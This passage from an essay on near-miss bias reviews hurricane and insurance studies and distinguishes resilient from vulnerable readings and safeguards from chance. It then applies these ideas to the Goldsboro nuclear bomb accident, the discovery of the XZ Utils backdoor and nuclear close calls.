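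Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, tested two personal traits as explanations, using another hurricane threat. Participants who read about an earlier near miss with no negative consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who read nothing about a near miss. Their willingness to take risks was no different. But they were more optimistic in general, and a statistical analysis suggested that the near-miss information affected their choices by way of this optimism. (Those who read about a near miss with obvious bad effects did not become less careful, and Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examine why some near misses lead to complacency and others to action.)

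The finding about optimism is a little odd, because psychologists usually treat general optimism as a fairly stable trait. If a paragraph about a storm can shift it, the questions probably measure something closer to mood. The analysis also cannot prove that optimism caused the choices. The paragraph may have made people feel both cheerful and safe, and only the feeling of safety may have affected what they did. Researchers would have to change optimism and perceived danger separately to learn whether one or both affected the choices.

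Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, argues that people make this error because they neglect the *base rate*, which is how often failure happens in general, and give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them, such as a vivid escape. He ran four studies to test whether people do this more when they think about a situation concretely rather than abstractly. The idea comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them, for example in time or space.

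*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, a later project in which many laboratories agreed on their methods in advance, found only limited evidence for that theory's predictions. One estimated effect size was 0.006, which is practically zero. The laboratories tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, while Kirshner asks how concrete thinking affects judgements after a near miss, so his results could still hold. But the theory now gives less reason to expect them. Neglect of base rates does not depend on the theory and remains a plausible part of the explanation.

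### What a written scenario leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from people who read about an escape and then said what they would do. A big advantage of this method is that the researchers decide who reads about the escape. People who have escaped a real flood differ from people who have not, for example in where they live, and those differences could explain their choices.

But the people in these experiments only read about storms, and a real escape may be frightening enough to make people more careful. Real decisions also involve neighbours, evacuation orders, the cost of a motel and a new forecast every few hours, all of which could outweigh the memory of one earlier storm. The basketball coaches who kept the same line-up after a narrow win show that people do treat luck as success in their real work. The best evidence on how people protect life and property, though, comes from those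 whom a hurricane has narrowly missed.

### Florida after Hurricane Dorian

In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to hit the east coast of Florida. It strengthened to Category 5, the top of the scale, and then turned away without making landfall in the state. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 871 people by telephone between 29 August and 2 September, while the storm was still approaching. All lived in flood-prone areas in the forecast path. Several months later, 255 of the same households answered a second survey.

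In both surveys, people reported how worried they were about flooding at their home, how concerned they were about its consequences, how likely they thought a flood was in any given year, and what they thought repairs would cost. All four measures were lower after the storm, but only the fall in worry was statistically significant. Average worry fell from 2.6 to 2.4 (*p* = 0.017), meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large less than 2 per cent of the time.

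People felt less worried, but the probability they gave did not clearly change. This appears to match what Dillon and Tinsley's distinction predicts, but the support is weak for several reasons.

The survey's most important limitation is its timing. The "before" survey took place during some of the most frightening days of the year, and people should be more worried about flooding with a major hurricane offshore than on a calm day months later. Near-miss bias would mean that people ended up less worried than they were before Hurricane Dorian formed, or less worried than similar people whom no storm had threatened. The survey includes neither comparison.

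The probability estimates would also have stayed steady if every respondent had reasoned well. They were estimating the yearly chance of a flood, and one approaching storm hardly changes how often a house floods over the long run. A sensible person would therefore give much the same answer in September and in spring.

The change in worry is also small. With four measures, a cautious statistician would divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by four to allow for the extra chances of finding something by luck. The result narrowly misses that stricter threshold of 0.0125. De Wolf and colleagues call the support for their hypothesis partial.

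Dorian also did not feel like a near miss to everyone. During the threat, a quarter of respondents did not know that they lived in an area the storm could affect, so they had little to feel relieved about. While 65 per cent were worried that Dorian would damage their home or belongings, only 36 per cent were worried about flooding in general. The question the researchers repeated was about flooding in general, so the answers may not show much of the relief people felt at escaping this storm.

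The one large change in the surveys was in risk aversion, measured by asking people how willing they were in general to take risks. It fell from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale. De Wolf and colleagues think that people become more cautious in an emergency and less so afterwards, which seems plausible, though the second survey was partly online and that could also have affected the answers. In the 2015 hurricane scenario, by contrast, willingness to take risks did not vary with the near-miss information. Reading a few paragraphs probably does not frighten people much, so written scenarios would miss any effect of fear fading after a real escape.

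In an exploratory analysis, people whose homes had flooded before were more likely to become less worried and less concerned after Hurricane Dorian. They had also been more worried during the threat, so their worry had more room to drop. Without a survey from before the storm, it is hard to tell which of them had become complacent and which had just calmed down.

The sample also has limits. Only 12 per cent of the people the interviewers approached took part in the first survey, and fewer than a third of those took part in the second. Nearly half were 65 or older, about twice the share in Florida's coastal counties. De Wolf and colleagues checked that the second group resembled the first, and the average age was 62 in both. That makes it less likely that the changes come from a different mix of respondents, but it does not make either group typical of the coastal population.

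These answers describe feelings and estimates, so the comparison does not show whether anyone dropped an insurance policy or decided to stay home for the next hurricane.

### Leaving home for a storm that missed

In a 1998 study, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined actual evacuations. As Dillon recounts, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran followed the same year. Dow and Cutter asked whether South Carolina residents who had evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha were less willing to leave for Fran, a "cry wolf" effect in which a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning. They found no evidence of this effect. The earlier evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

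The cry wolf effect differs slightly from near-miss bias. People who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and returned to undamaged houses had reason to doubt the forecasters. Near-miss bias is most likely to affect people who stayed and were unharmed, because they had real or apparent reason to believe that staying was safe. A study of evacuees therefore provides little evidence about them. The two ideas overlap because people in either group could decide that hurricanes are less dangerous than officials claim.

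The result is a reason not to read too much into the experiments. Scenarios that differ by one paragraph can show that an earlier escape affects choices when people have little else to consider. On the South Carolina coast, people also had a new storm to think about. Dillon accepts that preparation depends on the current storm and the neighbours' decisions as well as on earlier storms. An earlier escape could matter much less to someone watching the whole street leave than to someone choosing insurance alone at home.

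## Resilient and vulnerable: two readings of the same near miss

In Dillon's example, a chance arrangement of trees saves a house from a mudslide. Afterwards the owner may conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that the next slide will destroy it. Dillon writes that every near miss has "some plasticity in interpretation", so people can take it as evidence that a threat is serious or that it hardly matters.

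In most of the experiments on near-miss bias, people found the near miss reassuring. In 2012 Tinsley and colleagues asked whether the bias would persist if people saw the near miss as a warning instead. They distinguished what researchers call "resilient" near misses, which people interpret as disasters that did not happen, from "vulnerable" near misses, which people interpret as disasters that almost happened. The terms *resilient reading* and *vulnerable reading* are clearer, because the difference is in how people see the event.

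When a hurricane almost floods a house, "it didn't flood" and "it almost flooded" are both true, but someone thinking the first is picturing a dry house and someone thinking the second is picturing a wet one.

### A definition that leaves out skill

Tinsley and colleagues count only escapes by chance as near misses, so they exclude disasters that somebody averts by last-minute heroics. Gliding a plane with dead engines to a safe landing would not count, and neither would a fire that the sprinklers put out.

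Dillon defines a near miss as resilient if avoiding the disaster makes people see the system as resilient, and as vulnerable if it makes them see the system as vulnerable. Neither definition depends on whether the system really is resilient, so a lucky escape in these studies counts as a resilient near miss if people find it reassuring.

### Evacuations, cruises and oil wells

Tinsley and colleagues tested the distinction in three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. Their participants ranged from people with little expertise in hazards to people with a good deal of it.

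People who saw the earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen consistently underestimated the danger of the next hazardous situation. They also made riskier decisions, such as taking no measures against the hazard. Seeing the near miss as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged people to protect themselves.

The settings matter because their stakes differ. A family that stays home in a hurricane risks its own members' safety and may have only a few hours to decide. Someone considering a cruise can go another month. A decision about a deep-water well can endanger a crew and a long stretch of coast, and the people making it usually have engineers and procedures to help them. If the bias appeared only in the hurricane case, panic or inexperience might explain it. The oil-drilling result makes that explanation less plausible, although a written scenario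 about a well leaves out the engineers and procedures.

### Is a vulnerable reading a frame or a fact?

The experiments depend on getting some people to see an escape one way and others to see it the other way. How researchers do this affects what the results mean. Suppose (this example is invented) that people read one of three accounts of last year's hurricane before deciding whether to insure their house:

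- *Account A.* The hurricane turned away 30 miles from your house, and your house was undamaged.
- *Account B.* The hurricane turned away 30 miles from your house. If it had kept going, it would have flooded your house.
- *Account C.* The hurricane turned away 30 miles from your house, and your house was undamaged. The wind brought a tree down through the roof next door.

Anyone who knows what hurricanes do could work out Account B from Account A, so the two differ only in emphasis. If people buy insurance more often after B than after A, the wording has changed how they interpret the near miss. Account C adds a fact, the damage next door, which is evidence about how strong the wind was and how exposed the street is. A person who buys insurance after learning about that damage may be reasoning soundly.

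Dillon's explanation of the vulnerable near miss includes parts of both Account B and Account C. She writes that an experience that highlights the harm the event could have caused "adds information" that counteracts the reassuring effect, which fits Account B. She also writes that the presence of harm makes people think of vulnerability, which fits Account C. The hurricane experiment that measured optimism also resembled Account C, because the escape that did not make people less careful had obvious bad effects.

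If only accounts like C made people more careful, it would be misleading to speak of two readings of the same near miss, since the near misses themselves would differ. An organisation that wants its staff to take an escape seriously would then need to look for evidence of nearby damage, and rewording the report would achieve little. Comparing all three accounts in one experiment would settle the question.

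### More careful than whom?

According to Dillon, people with vulnerable information are more likely to take precautions than people with resilient information. This comparison does not show that a frightening account of an escape makes people unusually careful.

Suppose that 60 in 100 people buy insurance when they have no information about earlier storms, and only 40 in 100 do after reading a reassuring account of an escape. If 60 in 100 buy it after reading an alarming account, the vulnerable reading has only undone the near-miss bias. If 80 in 100 do, it has also made people more careful than if they had never heard of the escape. Dillon's comparison holds in both cases.

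The evidence seems closer to the first case, in which the vulnerable reading mainly repairs the damage done by the basic near-miss effect. In the hurricane experiment that measured optimism, the people who had read about a harmless escape stood out. Tinsley and colleagues also describe the vulnerable reading as a counter to the basic effect.

Telling staff nothing about a near miss would work as well as an alarming account only if they did not already know about it. People who were on shift when a pipe burst without hurting anyone remember it, and many of them will have gone home relieved. Without a vulnerable account, they are likely to keep the resilient reading they have already formed.

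### Perceived danger and perceived probability

Dillon thinks an escape changes how dangerous a hazard seems, but not how probable it seems. The homeowner with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $100,000 flood shows why this is hard to establish. Suppose she buys her $1,500 policy whenever the yearly loss she *feels* she faces is more than $1,500.

| State of mind | Felt probability | Felt damage | Felt yearly loss | Buys? |
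|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the storm | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Resilient reading shrinks the damage | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Resilient reading shrinks the probability | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Vulnerable reading restores both | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

Both resilient rows lead to the same choice, so researchers cannot tell from choices alone which quantity changed. They have to ask people about danger and probability separately and check which answer correlates with the choice.

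The wording of the questions matters here because "dangerous" is ambiguous. A participant who says that a hurricane now seems less dangerous may mean that it would do less damage or that it is less likely to come. The survey around Hurricane Dorian avoided this ambiguity by asking for a repair bill in dollars.

The difference between danger and probability affects how officials can warn people. If escaping harm made people underestimate its probability, officials could respond by publishing the odds more clearly. But Dillon warns that objective facts about costs and calculated risk may not be enough to make people act, because people with different near-miss experiences will evaluate the same facts differently. She thinks the accompanying narrative matters, and that people who have had a resilient near miss may need extra information about possible harm.

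### Why people differ

An experimenter can push people towards one reading, but outside the laboratory people form their own. In *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) studied how people come to define an event as resilient or vulnerable, and how that definition affects their view of the risk and their preparations for the next event. They treated the reading as something to measure and explain, whereas the 2012 experiments mainly used it to explain people's choices.

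Part of the answer seems to be that some people are more likely than others to see a near miss as a warning. In *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, Rosoff, John and Cui (2017) developed a questionnaire to measure this tendency, the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale. They recruited 298 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online tasks, and cut the questionnaire from 21 items to ten.

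The name of the method looks forbidding, but the idea is simple. "Polytomous" means that each item has more than two possible answers, for example five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Item response theory assumes that each person has some underlying level of the tendency, written θ, and that this level affects how they answer. In one standard version of the model, the probability that a person chooses answer *k* or a higher one is

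P(answer ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ))).

Here *b*ₖ is the level of θ at which a person has a 50% chance of choosing answer *k* or higher, and *a* measures how sharply the item separates people above that level from people below it.

Suppose one person has θ = 1 and tends towards vulnerable readings, another has θ = −1 and tends towards resilient readings, and *b*ₖ is 0. On an item with *a* = 2, the first person gives answer *k* or higher 88 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent, so the answer is a good guide to which kind of person gave it. On an item with *a* = 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent, so the answer is a poor guide. Researchers shorten a questionnaire partly by dropping items with low *a*. They also check that the remaining items measure a single tendency and give consistent results, and Rosoff and colleagues examined both.

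To show that the new scale measures something different, they then compared it with existing scales for risk-taking and locus of control (how far people think that they, rather than outside forces, control what happens to them). Finally, they used people's scores to predict their responses to a scenario about a near-miss disaster. They concluded that responses depend on the person's tendency as well as the nature of the event.

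Calling this tendency a psychological trait implies that it lasts. Researchers could test this by giving the same people the questionnaire again some months later, preferably with a storm in between. A paragraph about a storm easily shifted people's general optimism, which is some reason for caution about calling the tendency a trait.

If the tendency is real, two careful reviewers could study the same file and disagree about how worrying an escape was just because one is more easily reassured. Reviews usually involve groups, and Dillon asks which reading would dominate if some members of a group had experienced resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones, a question she regards as open.

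An experiment on insurance markets suggests that groups may not respond to near misses as individuals do. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance under strategic uncertainty, when people could not be sure how others would act, but did not change how people evaluated insurance individually. One possible explanation is that participants kept their own view of the risk but adjusted to how they expected others to react. Something similar could happen in a review meeting if a member who privately finds a near miss alarming goes along with colleagues who she assumes are reassured.

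### When the labels become facts about the event

"Resilient" and "vulnerable" sound like descriptions of a system, so an engineer who hears of a "resilient near miss" is likely to picture a system that coped. At least one summary for safety professionals explains the labels this way, describing a resilient near miss as one in which people did well at preventing the accident and a vulnerable near miss as one in which luck prevented it. It adds that the labels are ways of seeing a near miss, but a reader who forgets this will think they distinguish near misses by what prevented the accident.

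How people read a near miss and what stopped the harm can vary independently, so there are four combinations:

| What stopped the harm | Resilient reading | Vulnerable reading |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard | A plant manager is reassured because the sprinklers put out a fire | Boisjoly is more frightened after the secondary O-ring holds on flight 51-B |
| Chance | A homeowner cancels her flood insurance because the hurricane turned away | Her neighbour buys flood insurance because the hurricane nearly hit |

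Tinsley and colleagues studied only the bottom row, and their labels "resilient" and "vulnerable" refer to its two columns. In the engineer's version, the labels refer to the top and bottom rows, respectively.

Anyone who applies the research with the engineer's meanings will badly misread it. Tinsley and colleagues found that vulnerable near misses encourage precautions. If "vulnerable" means that luck prevented the harm, this would mean that lucky escapes make people careful, which is nearly the opposite of near-miss bias. They also found that resilient near misses lead to riskier decisions, which the same reader would take to mean that working safeguards make people reckless. That may sometimes be true, but these experiments did not test it. A manager who believed it might stop telling staff when a safeguard had worked, and they would then lose useful information about which safeguards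 to rely on.

Records can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a chemical plant logs 40 near misses in a year, and reviewers mark 30 of them "resilient" because the events did not seem very worrying. Safeguards prevented harm in ten of those 30, and chance prevented it in the other 20. The next safety manager takes "resilient" to mean that a safeguard worked, and tells the board that the plant's safeguards succeeded 30 times. Every entry is correct in the sense the reviewers intended, but the manager has counted 20 lucky escapes as successful safeguards.

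If some people are more inclined than others to see near misses as resilient, as Rosoff and colleagues conclude, two plants with identical events could report different numbers of "resilient" near misses. A company comparing the plants on those numbers would reward the one whose reviewers were more easily reassured.

### Correcting a judgement or frightening people

Tinsley and colleagues say that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen "illegitimately underestimate" the danger that follows, which implies that there is a legitimate estimate. A vulnerable reading corrects people's judgement if it brings them closer to that estimate, but only frightens them if it makes them more cautious regardless of the real risk.

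An experiment in which precautions are worth taking cannot show whether a vulnerable account of a near miss corrects a mistake or just scares people, because people who reason well and people who are scared will both take precautions. Suppose the homeowner has a cousin on higher ground, whose house has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of the same $100,000 flood. Her expected loss is $200 a year, so a $1,500 insurance policy is a bad buy. Last year's hurricane would have flooded both houses if it had not turned away. If a vulnerable account of that storm persuades the homeowner to keep her policy but does not persuade the cousin to buy one, it has corrected a mistake. If both women buy insurance, it has probably just scared them.

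The 2011 evacuation study came closest to this test, because it varied the stated odds of damage, and an earlier escape still swayed people's choices. Although the study concerned reassurance, its result makes it more plausible that an alarming account would also sway people largely regardless of the odds.

There is a good argument that the vulnerable reading informs the homeowner as well as scaring her. The dry house shows what happened when the storm turned away, but the next storm may not turn, so what this one would have done on a straight course is closer to what she needs to know. If the resilient reading leaves this out, a vulnerable account gives her relevant information she was ignoring.

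Kirshner, by contrast, attributes the bias to neglect of the base rate. If he is right, a vivid description of the flood that nearly happened only adds a detail about the same case. It replaces the homeowner's comforting story with a frightening one, and she still hasn't used the 2 per cent. Her two mistakes may cancel out, so that she buys the policy she should, but the same description would mislead her cousin.

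Alarm does not always match risk. In *The day after the disaster* (2022), participants in a laboratory risk-taking task could move away from a region after a disaster there. Rare large disasters made them more inclined to leave than frequent small ones did, although the overall risk was the same. Near misses prompted only a small move towards safety, while suffering losses in a disaster prompted a much larger one. Some participants kept exposing themselves to danger even though they had all the experience and information they needed to avoid it. Near misses in this task were, if anything, slightly alarming, unlike the reassuring ones in the written scenarios. The difference may be that participants made repeated choices in a simulated world instead of reading about one earlier escape.

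Even if a vulnerable account mainly frightens people, it may still be worth using, depending on what the mistakes cost. If a false sense of safety leads the homeowner to cancel her policy, she loses an average of $500 a year, the difference between her expected loss and the premium. If a scare leads her cousin to buy a policy, the cousin loses an average of $1,300 a year. On these figures, frightening both women does more harm than reassuring both. But suppose the same $1,500 paid for a flood barrier that would prevent a $1 million loss. The homeowner's expected loss would be $20,000 a year and her cousin's $2,000, so both should buy the barrier, and frightening them would do no harm. When the possible loss is very large and the precaution is fairly cheap, too much alarm is a much smaller mistake than too little.

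This assumes that the precaution works. A frightened owner may buy the most visible protection when she needs a different kind. To choose well, she has to find out what kept the water out last time.

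## Harm stopped by a safeguard and harm stopped by chance

If a sea wall kept a homeowner's house dry, she can inspect the wall and assess whether it would hold against a bigger storm. If the house stayed dry because the storm turned away, she has no safeguard to inspect and the house is as exposed as before. She can't tell which happened from how she feels about the escape, so she needs to sort near misses by what prevented the harm, regardless of how people interpreted them afterwards.

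A safeguard stopped the harm if the hazard reached the safeguard, the safeguard worked, and harm would have followed if it had failed. Chance stopped the harm if an incidental fact prevented it, such as the hour, the wind or who happened to be in the room. To apply either definition, a reviewer has to judge what would have happened if the safeguard had failed or the incidental fact had been different.

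### Two tests and a falling beam

Two thought experiments help distinguish harm stopped by a safeguard from harm stopped by chance. In the *removal test*, an investigator imagines the same event without the safeguard and judges whether harm would have followed. In the *variation test*, the investigator leaves every safeguard in place, changes the incidental facts (the time, the place, who was present), and judges whether harm would have followed in any of the new versions.

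Suppose a crane drops a steel beam onto a pavement and nobody gets hurt. The four cases below are invented.

| The case | Remove the safeguard: does the beam hit anyone? | Vary the incidental facts: does the beam hit anyone? | What stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday noon. A fence closes the whole pavement. | Yes | No | The fence |
| Sunday dawn. The only safeguard is a faded warning sign. | No | Yes | Chance |
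| Sunday dawn. A fence closes the whole pavement. | No | No | The empty street, but the fence would have been enough |
| Weekday noon. A fence closes half the pavement, and the beam lands on that half. | Yes | Yes | The fence and chance together |

A reviewer who used only one test would confuse some of these cases. The removal test gives the same result for the sign and the good fence at dawn, though the fence would have protected people at noon and the sign would not. The variation test gives the same result for the good fence at dawn and at noon, though the fence had people to keep out only at noon.

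The last row matters most in practice because many real near misses belong there. An engineer could truthfully report that the fence stopped the harm, but the beam could as easily have landed on the other half of the pavement.

A weakness of the variation test is that the reviewer must decide how much to vary. Allowing every variation would make every escape count as luck, because a strong enough gust could throw the beam over any fence, while allowing none would rule out luck entirely. A sensible choice is to vary conditions as much as they will vary on future occasions. If the crane works all week in ordinary winds, the reviewer should consider any day of the week and any ordinary wind. If the company has a rule that it lifts beams only at dawn on Sundays, the rule counts as a safeguard because it ensures that lifts happen when the street is empty.

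### Two ways to misjudge the cause

Of the four combinations of cause and reading, two contain a mistake.

| What stopped the harm | The reviewer is reassured | The reviewer is alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard | Reasonable, for that safeguard and those conditions | A mistake if she thinks nothing stood between the hazard and the harm |
| Chance | A mistake: she takes luck for safety | Reasonable, if she then looks for the missing safeguard |

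Officials seem to have mistaken luck for safety when they reviewed American nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s. Engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found that they could not predict when some weapons might explode in an accident such as a fire or a crash, or even show how unsafe a given weapon was. On one view, that uncertainty was a reason to replace the whole stockpile. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), senior officials chose further studies and gradual improvement instead, because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. The Sandia engineers found this disturbing. Replacing the stockpile would have been enormously expensive, so the officials may have had good reasons to go slowly. But the lack of an explosion did not show whether the safety devices had worked or chance had prevented one.

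People can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a train driver misses a red signal and the automatic brakes stop the train 200 metres short of a junction. A newspaper reports that the passengers were seconds from death. If the railway's managers believe it, they may spend millions replacing brakes that worked and leave a level crossing elsewhere unprotected. Drivers who see the uproar may also stop reporting when the brakes activate.

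Alarm can be reasonable even when a safeguard worked. The managers should still ask why the driver missed the signal, and Boisjoly had good reason to be frightened after flight 51-B. But it is a mistake to overlook the safeguard or treat it as if it had failed.

How common this second mistake is remains unclear, because the experiments on near misses did not test for it.

### The Goldsboro bombs

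In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in midair near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the yield of this type of bomb at about four megatons. Neither bomb produced a nuclear explosion, and people have argued about why ever since.

The bomb that came closer landed by parachute, almost intact. A Sandia review of 1987, which Wellerstein quotes, gives the sequence:

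1. A pin kept the bomb's internal generator from starting. It had to move sideways to come out, so that a fall alone would not remove it, and the crew could pull it with a cord from the cockpit.
2. As the aircraft broke up, the weapons bay twisted and pulled the pin out.
3. The bomb dropped, which tugged a cable free and started the generator.
4. Pressure switches responded to the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
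5. The bomb hit the ground, and a switch in it sent the signal to fire.
6. One more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". The bomb did not explode.

Some accounts stress the devices that failed. Parker Jones, a Sandia scientist, wrote in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a catastrophe. He found that three of the four fail-safe devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He also concluded that this model of bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert (The Christian Science Monitor, *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*). The US government had long cited the same fail-safe devices to suggest that there was little or no danger.

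Other accounts stress the switch that held, which the National Security Archive says worked exactly as it was supposed to. In a film that Sandia made for its own staff, engineers explained that some people could say the bomb worked as designed, and others that every switch but one had operated.

These accounts largely agree on the facts but differ on what counts as a device failure. The pressure switches and the timer were there to check that the bomb had dropped. It had, so they worked as designed. The 1987 review describes everything after the pin as a natural consequence of the bomb falling free with its generator armed. On that description, only the pin and the cockpit switch could distinguish a crash from an attack, and the crash defeated the pin.

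Counting safety devices had misled people before the accident too. In 1958 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental explosion negligible, partly because a weapon needed "four separate control mechanisms" to detonate. But four mechanisms provide fewer than four chances to stop an accident if one violent event can set off several of them in a row.

If the cockpit switch had been set to "armed", the signal to fire would have gone through. By the removal test, a safeguard stopped the explosion, and the government's version is right about that much.

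The second bomb is close to a natural experiment for the variation test. It fell without a working parachute and hit the ground much harder. According to Sandia's 1961 report on the accident, as summarised by the National Security Archive, the impact turned the bomb's cockpit-controlled switch from "safe" to "armed". The bomb was not close to exploding, because the impact also broke the contacts inside the switch and the high-voltage battery had never come on. But the shock of a crash could evidently move the kind of switch that saved the first bomb. The engineers in the Sandia film also mention more than 30 incidents in which a switch of this type operated by accident.

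Goldsboro is therefore like the half-fenced pavement, because both a safeguard and chance prevented harm. The switch worked partly because it did not have the known fault and was not struck in the wrong place at the wrong moment. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told a meeting in 1963 that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". His remark gives too little credit to the switch, which was designed to prevent such an explosion, but fairly describes how far anyone could rely on it.

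How an accident is described can affect what people change afterwards. People who hear only that the switch worked have no reason to change anything, and American bombers kept flying with nuclear weapons on airborne alert until another crash, in Greenland in 1968. If they hear instead only that three of the four devices failed, they might ask for more devices of the same sort, which the next crash could set off in the same way. More usefully, the 1961 analysts found that the cords meant for the crew had pulled out the pins during the break-up, and they urged the Air Force to speed up a change, already under way, that removed the cords.

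### Half a second and the XZ Utils backdoor

Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and won enough trust to publish new versions. Two versions from early 2024 contained a backdoor. On some systems, it attached itself to the program that handles remote logins and would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on those machines.

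Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while timing small software changes on a test version of Debian Linux. He needed little else running on the machine, but noticed that the login program was using a lot of processor time, even on attempts that failed at once because the username did not exist. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered some odd error messages from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March 2024, when the bad versions had reached mainly test releases and a few frequently updated editions of Linux.

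The discovery looks largely like luck. Nobody had assigned Freund to look for backdoors, and he said that finding this one had taken a lot of coincidences. If the attackers' code had been faster, there would have been no delay for him to notice. They were already removing other clues, and their second version included a workaround for the error messages.

But a safeguard also helped. Linux distributors put new software through months of test releases before it reaches the stable editions that most servers run, so that somebody will hit any problems first. Without that delay, the backdoor would probably have been on a huge number of working servers by the time Freund noticed it. By the removal test, the test releases therefore deserve some of the credit, along with Freund.

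People disagree about how the variation test applies here. If someone less curious had been in Freund's place, the backdoor would have survived at least a while longer. Defenders of open-source software could answer that thousands of other skilled people were using the test releases and could read the code, so one of them would have caught it before the stable editions came out. That may be true, but nobody can identify such a person, and the reviewers who were supposed to examine the code had already let it through. The evidence supports saying that a safeguard limited the spread and that the discovery depended heavily on Freund. We can only guess how many more months the backdoor would have lasted without him.

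### Reliable circumstances that nobody designed

Suppose a fireworks warehouse in the middle of a marsh blows up one night and hurts nobody, because nobody lives within two kilometres. The owners chose the site because the land was cheap.

The marsh is not a safeguard, since nobody put it there to protect people, but it doesn't look like luck either. There would still be no neighbours if the hour, the weather or the night watchman were different. In the next explosion, the marsh would protect people as reliably as a wall, and probably more reliably than many rules.

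The difference appears over time, because an organisation that relies on a wall has a reason to inspect it, and somebody will object if a builder wants to knock it down, but nobody has the job of watching the marsh. If the council drains the marsh for housing, the warehouse loses its protection without anybody making a decision about fireworks. Mild Florida mornings protected the shuttle launches before Challenger's last one in a similar way, but less reliably.

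A reviewer who finds such a circumstance can try to turn it into a safeguard. She should not dismiss it as luck or list it with the existing safeguards. Something similar happened at Goldsboro, where the second bomb buried itself in deep mud and searchers never recovered a component containing highly enriched uranium. Wellerstein describes how the government obtained a legal right over the land that stops anyone from digging there. The mud was already keeping people away from the uranium, and the legal right gave the government the authority to keep it that way.

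### Nuclear close calls: luck or prudence?

The question at Goldsboro was how a machine behaved. Historians also argue about whether luck prevented nuclear war, but in the cases they debate, someone's decision usually stopped the harm.

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report for the London think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues studied 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which a state might have used nuclear weapons through misjudgement, misperception or escalation. They excluded weapons accidents such as Goldsboro. They concluded that the world had been lucky and that inadvertent use was more likely than widely believed. In several cases the outcome depended on individuals who disobeyed instructions.

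Lewis and colleagues' best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet early-warning centre, when the system reported an American missile launch in September 1983. The rules required him to pass the alert up to the General Staff. He reported a false alarm instead, although he later admitted he had not been certain. Lewis and colleagues credit his training as a scientist with letting him question the data in a way that ordinary operators could not have.

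In other cases, warnings did not reach the people who needed them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States told Moscow that it would use practice depth charges against Soviet submarines, but nobody told their crews. The Conversation credits one submariner's chance pause with preventing a nuclear war, and notes that the former US secretary of state Dean Acheson attributed the crisis's peaceful end to "just plain dumb luck". In 1995, a cable that should have warned Russian radar operators about the launch of a research rocket from Norway got lost. Their radar correctly detected the rocket, but they mistook it for a Trident missile.

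Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, takes the opposite view. He argues that none of these incidents came close to nuclear war, and he credits safeguards and human judgement for that. The 13 cases contain some support for him. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from an exercise tape and a faulty computer chip, ended when people found the fault. Petrov was also several steps away from any launch. If he had passed the alert on, ground radars would have shown no missiles a few minutes later, and senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide to fire. And if caution won 13 times out of 13, perhaps caution is simply how people behave when they face nuclear war. (This last point is weaker than it looks. If caution had lost, the case would be on a list of wars instead of a list of close calls.)

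If an obedient officer had been in Petrov's place, the alert would have reached the General Staff. The result of the removal test therefore depends on whether Soviet leaders, with a few minutes to decide and relations with Washington very bad, would have waited for the radars, which nobody knows. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the danger in this case rests on the assumption that the alert would have set off retaliation.

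Pelopidas, who also co-wrote the Chatham House report, has studied why scholars neglect luck. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) discusses three sources of overconfidence about managing nuclear crises and disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) proposes a definition of nuclear luck and discusses it in relation to the limits of control and knowledge. He notes that political and military leaders have long admitted that luck played a part, while researchers have left it out of their explanations.

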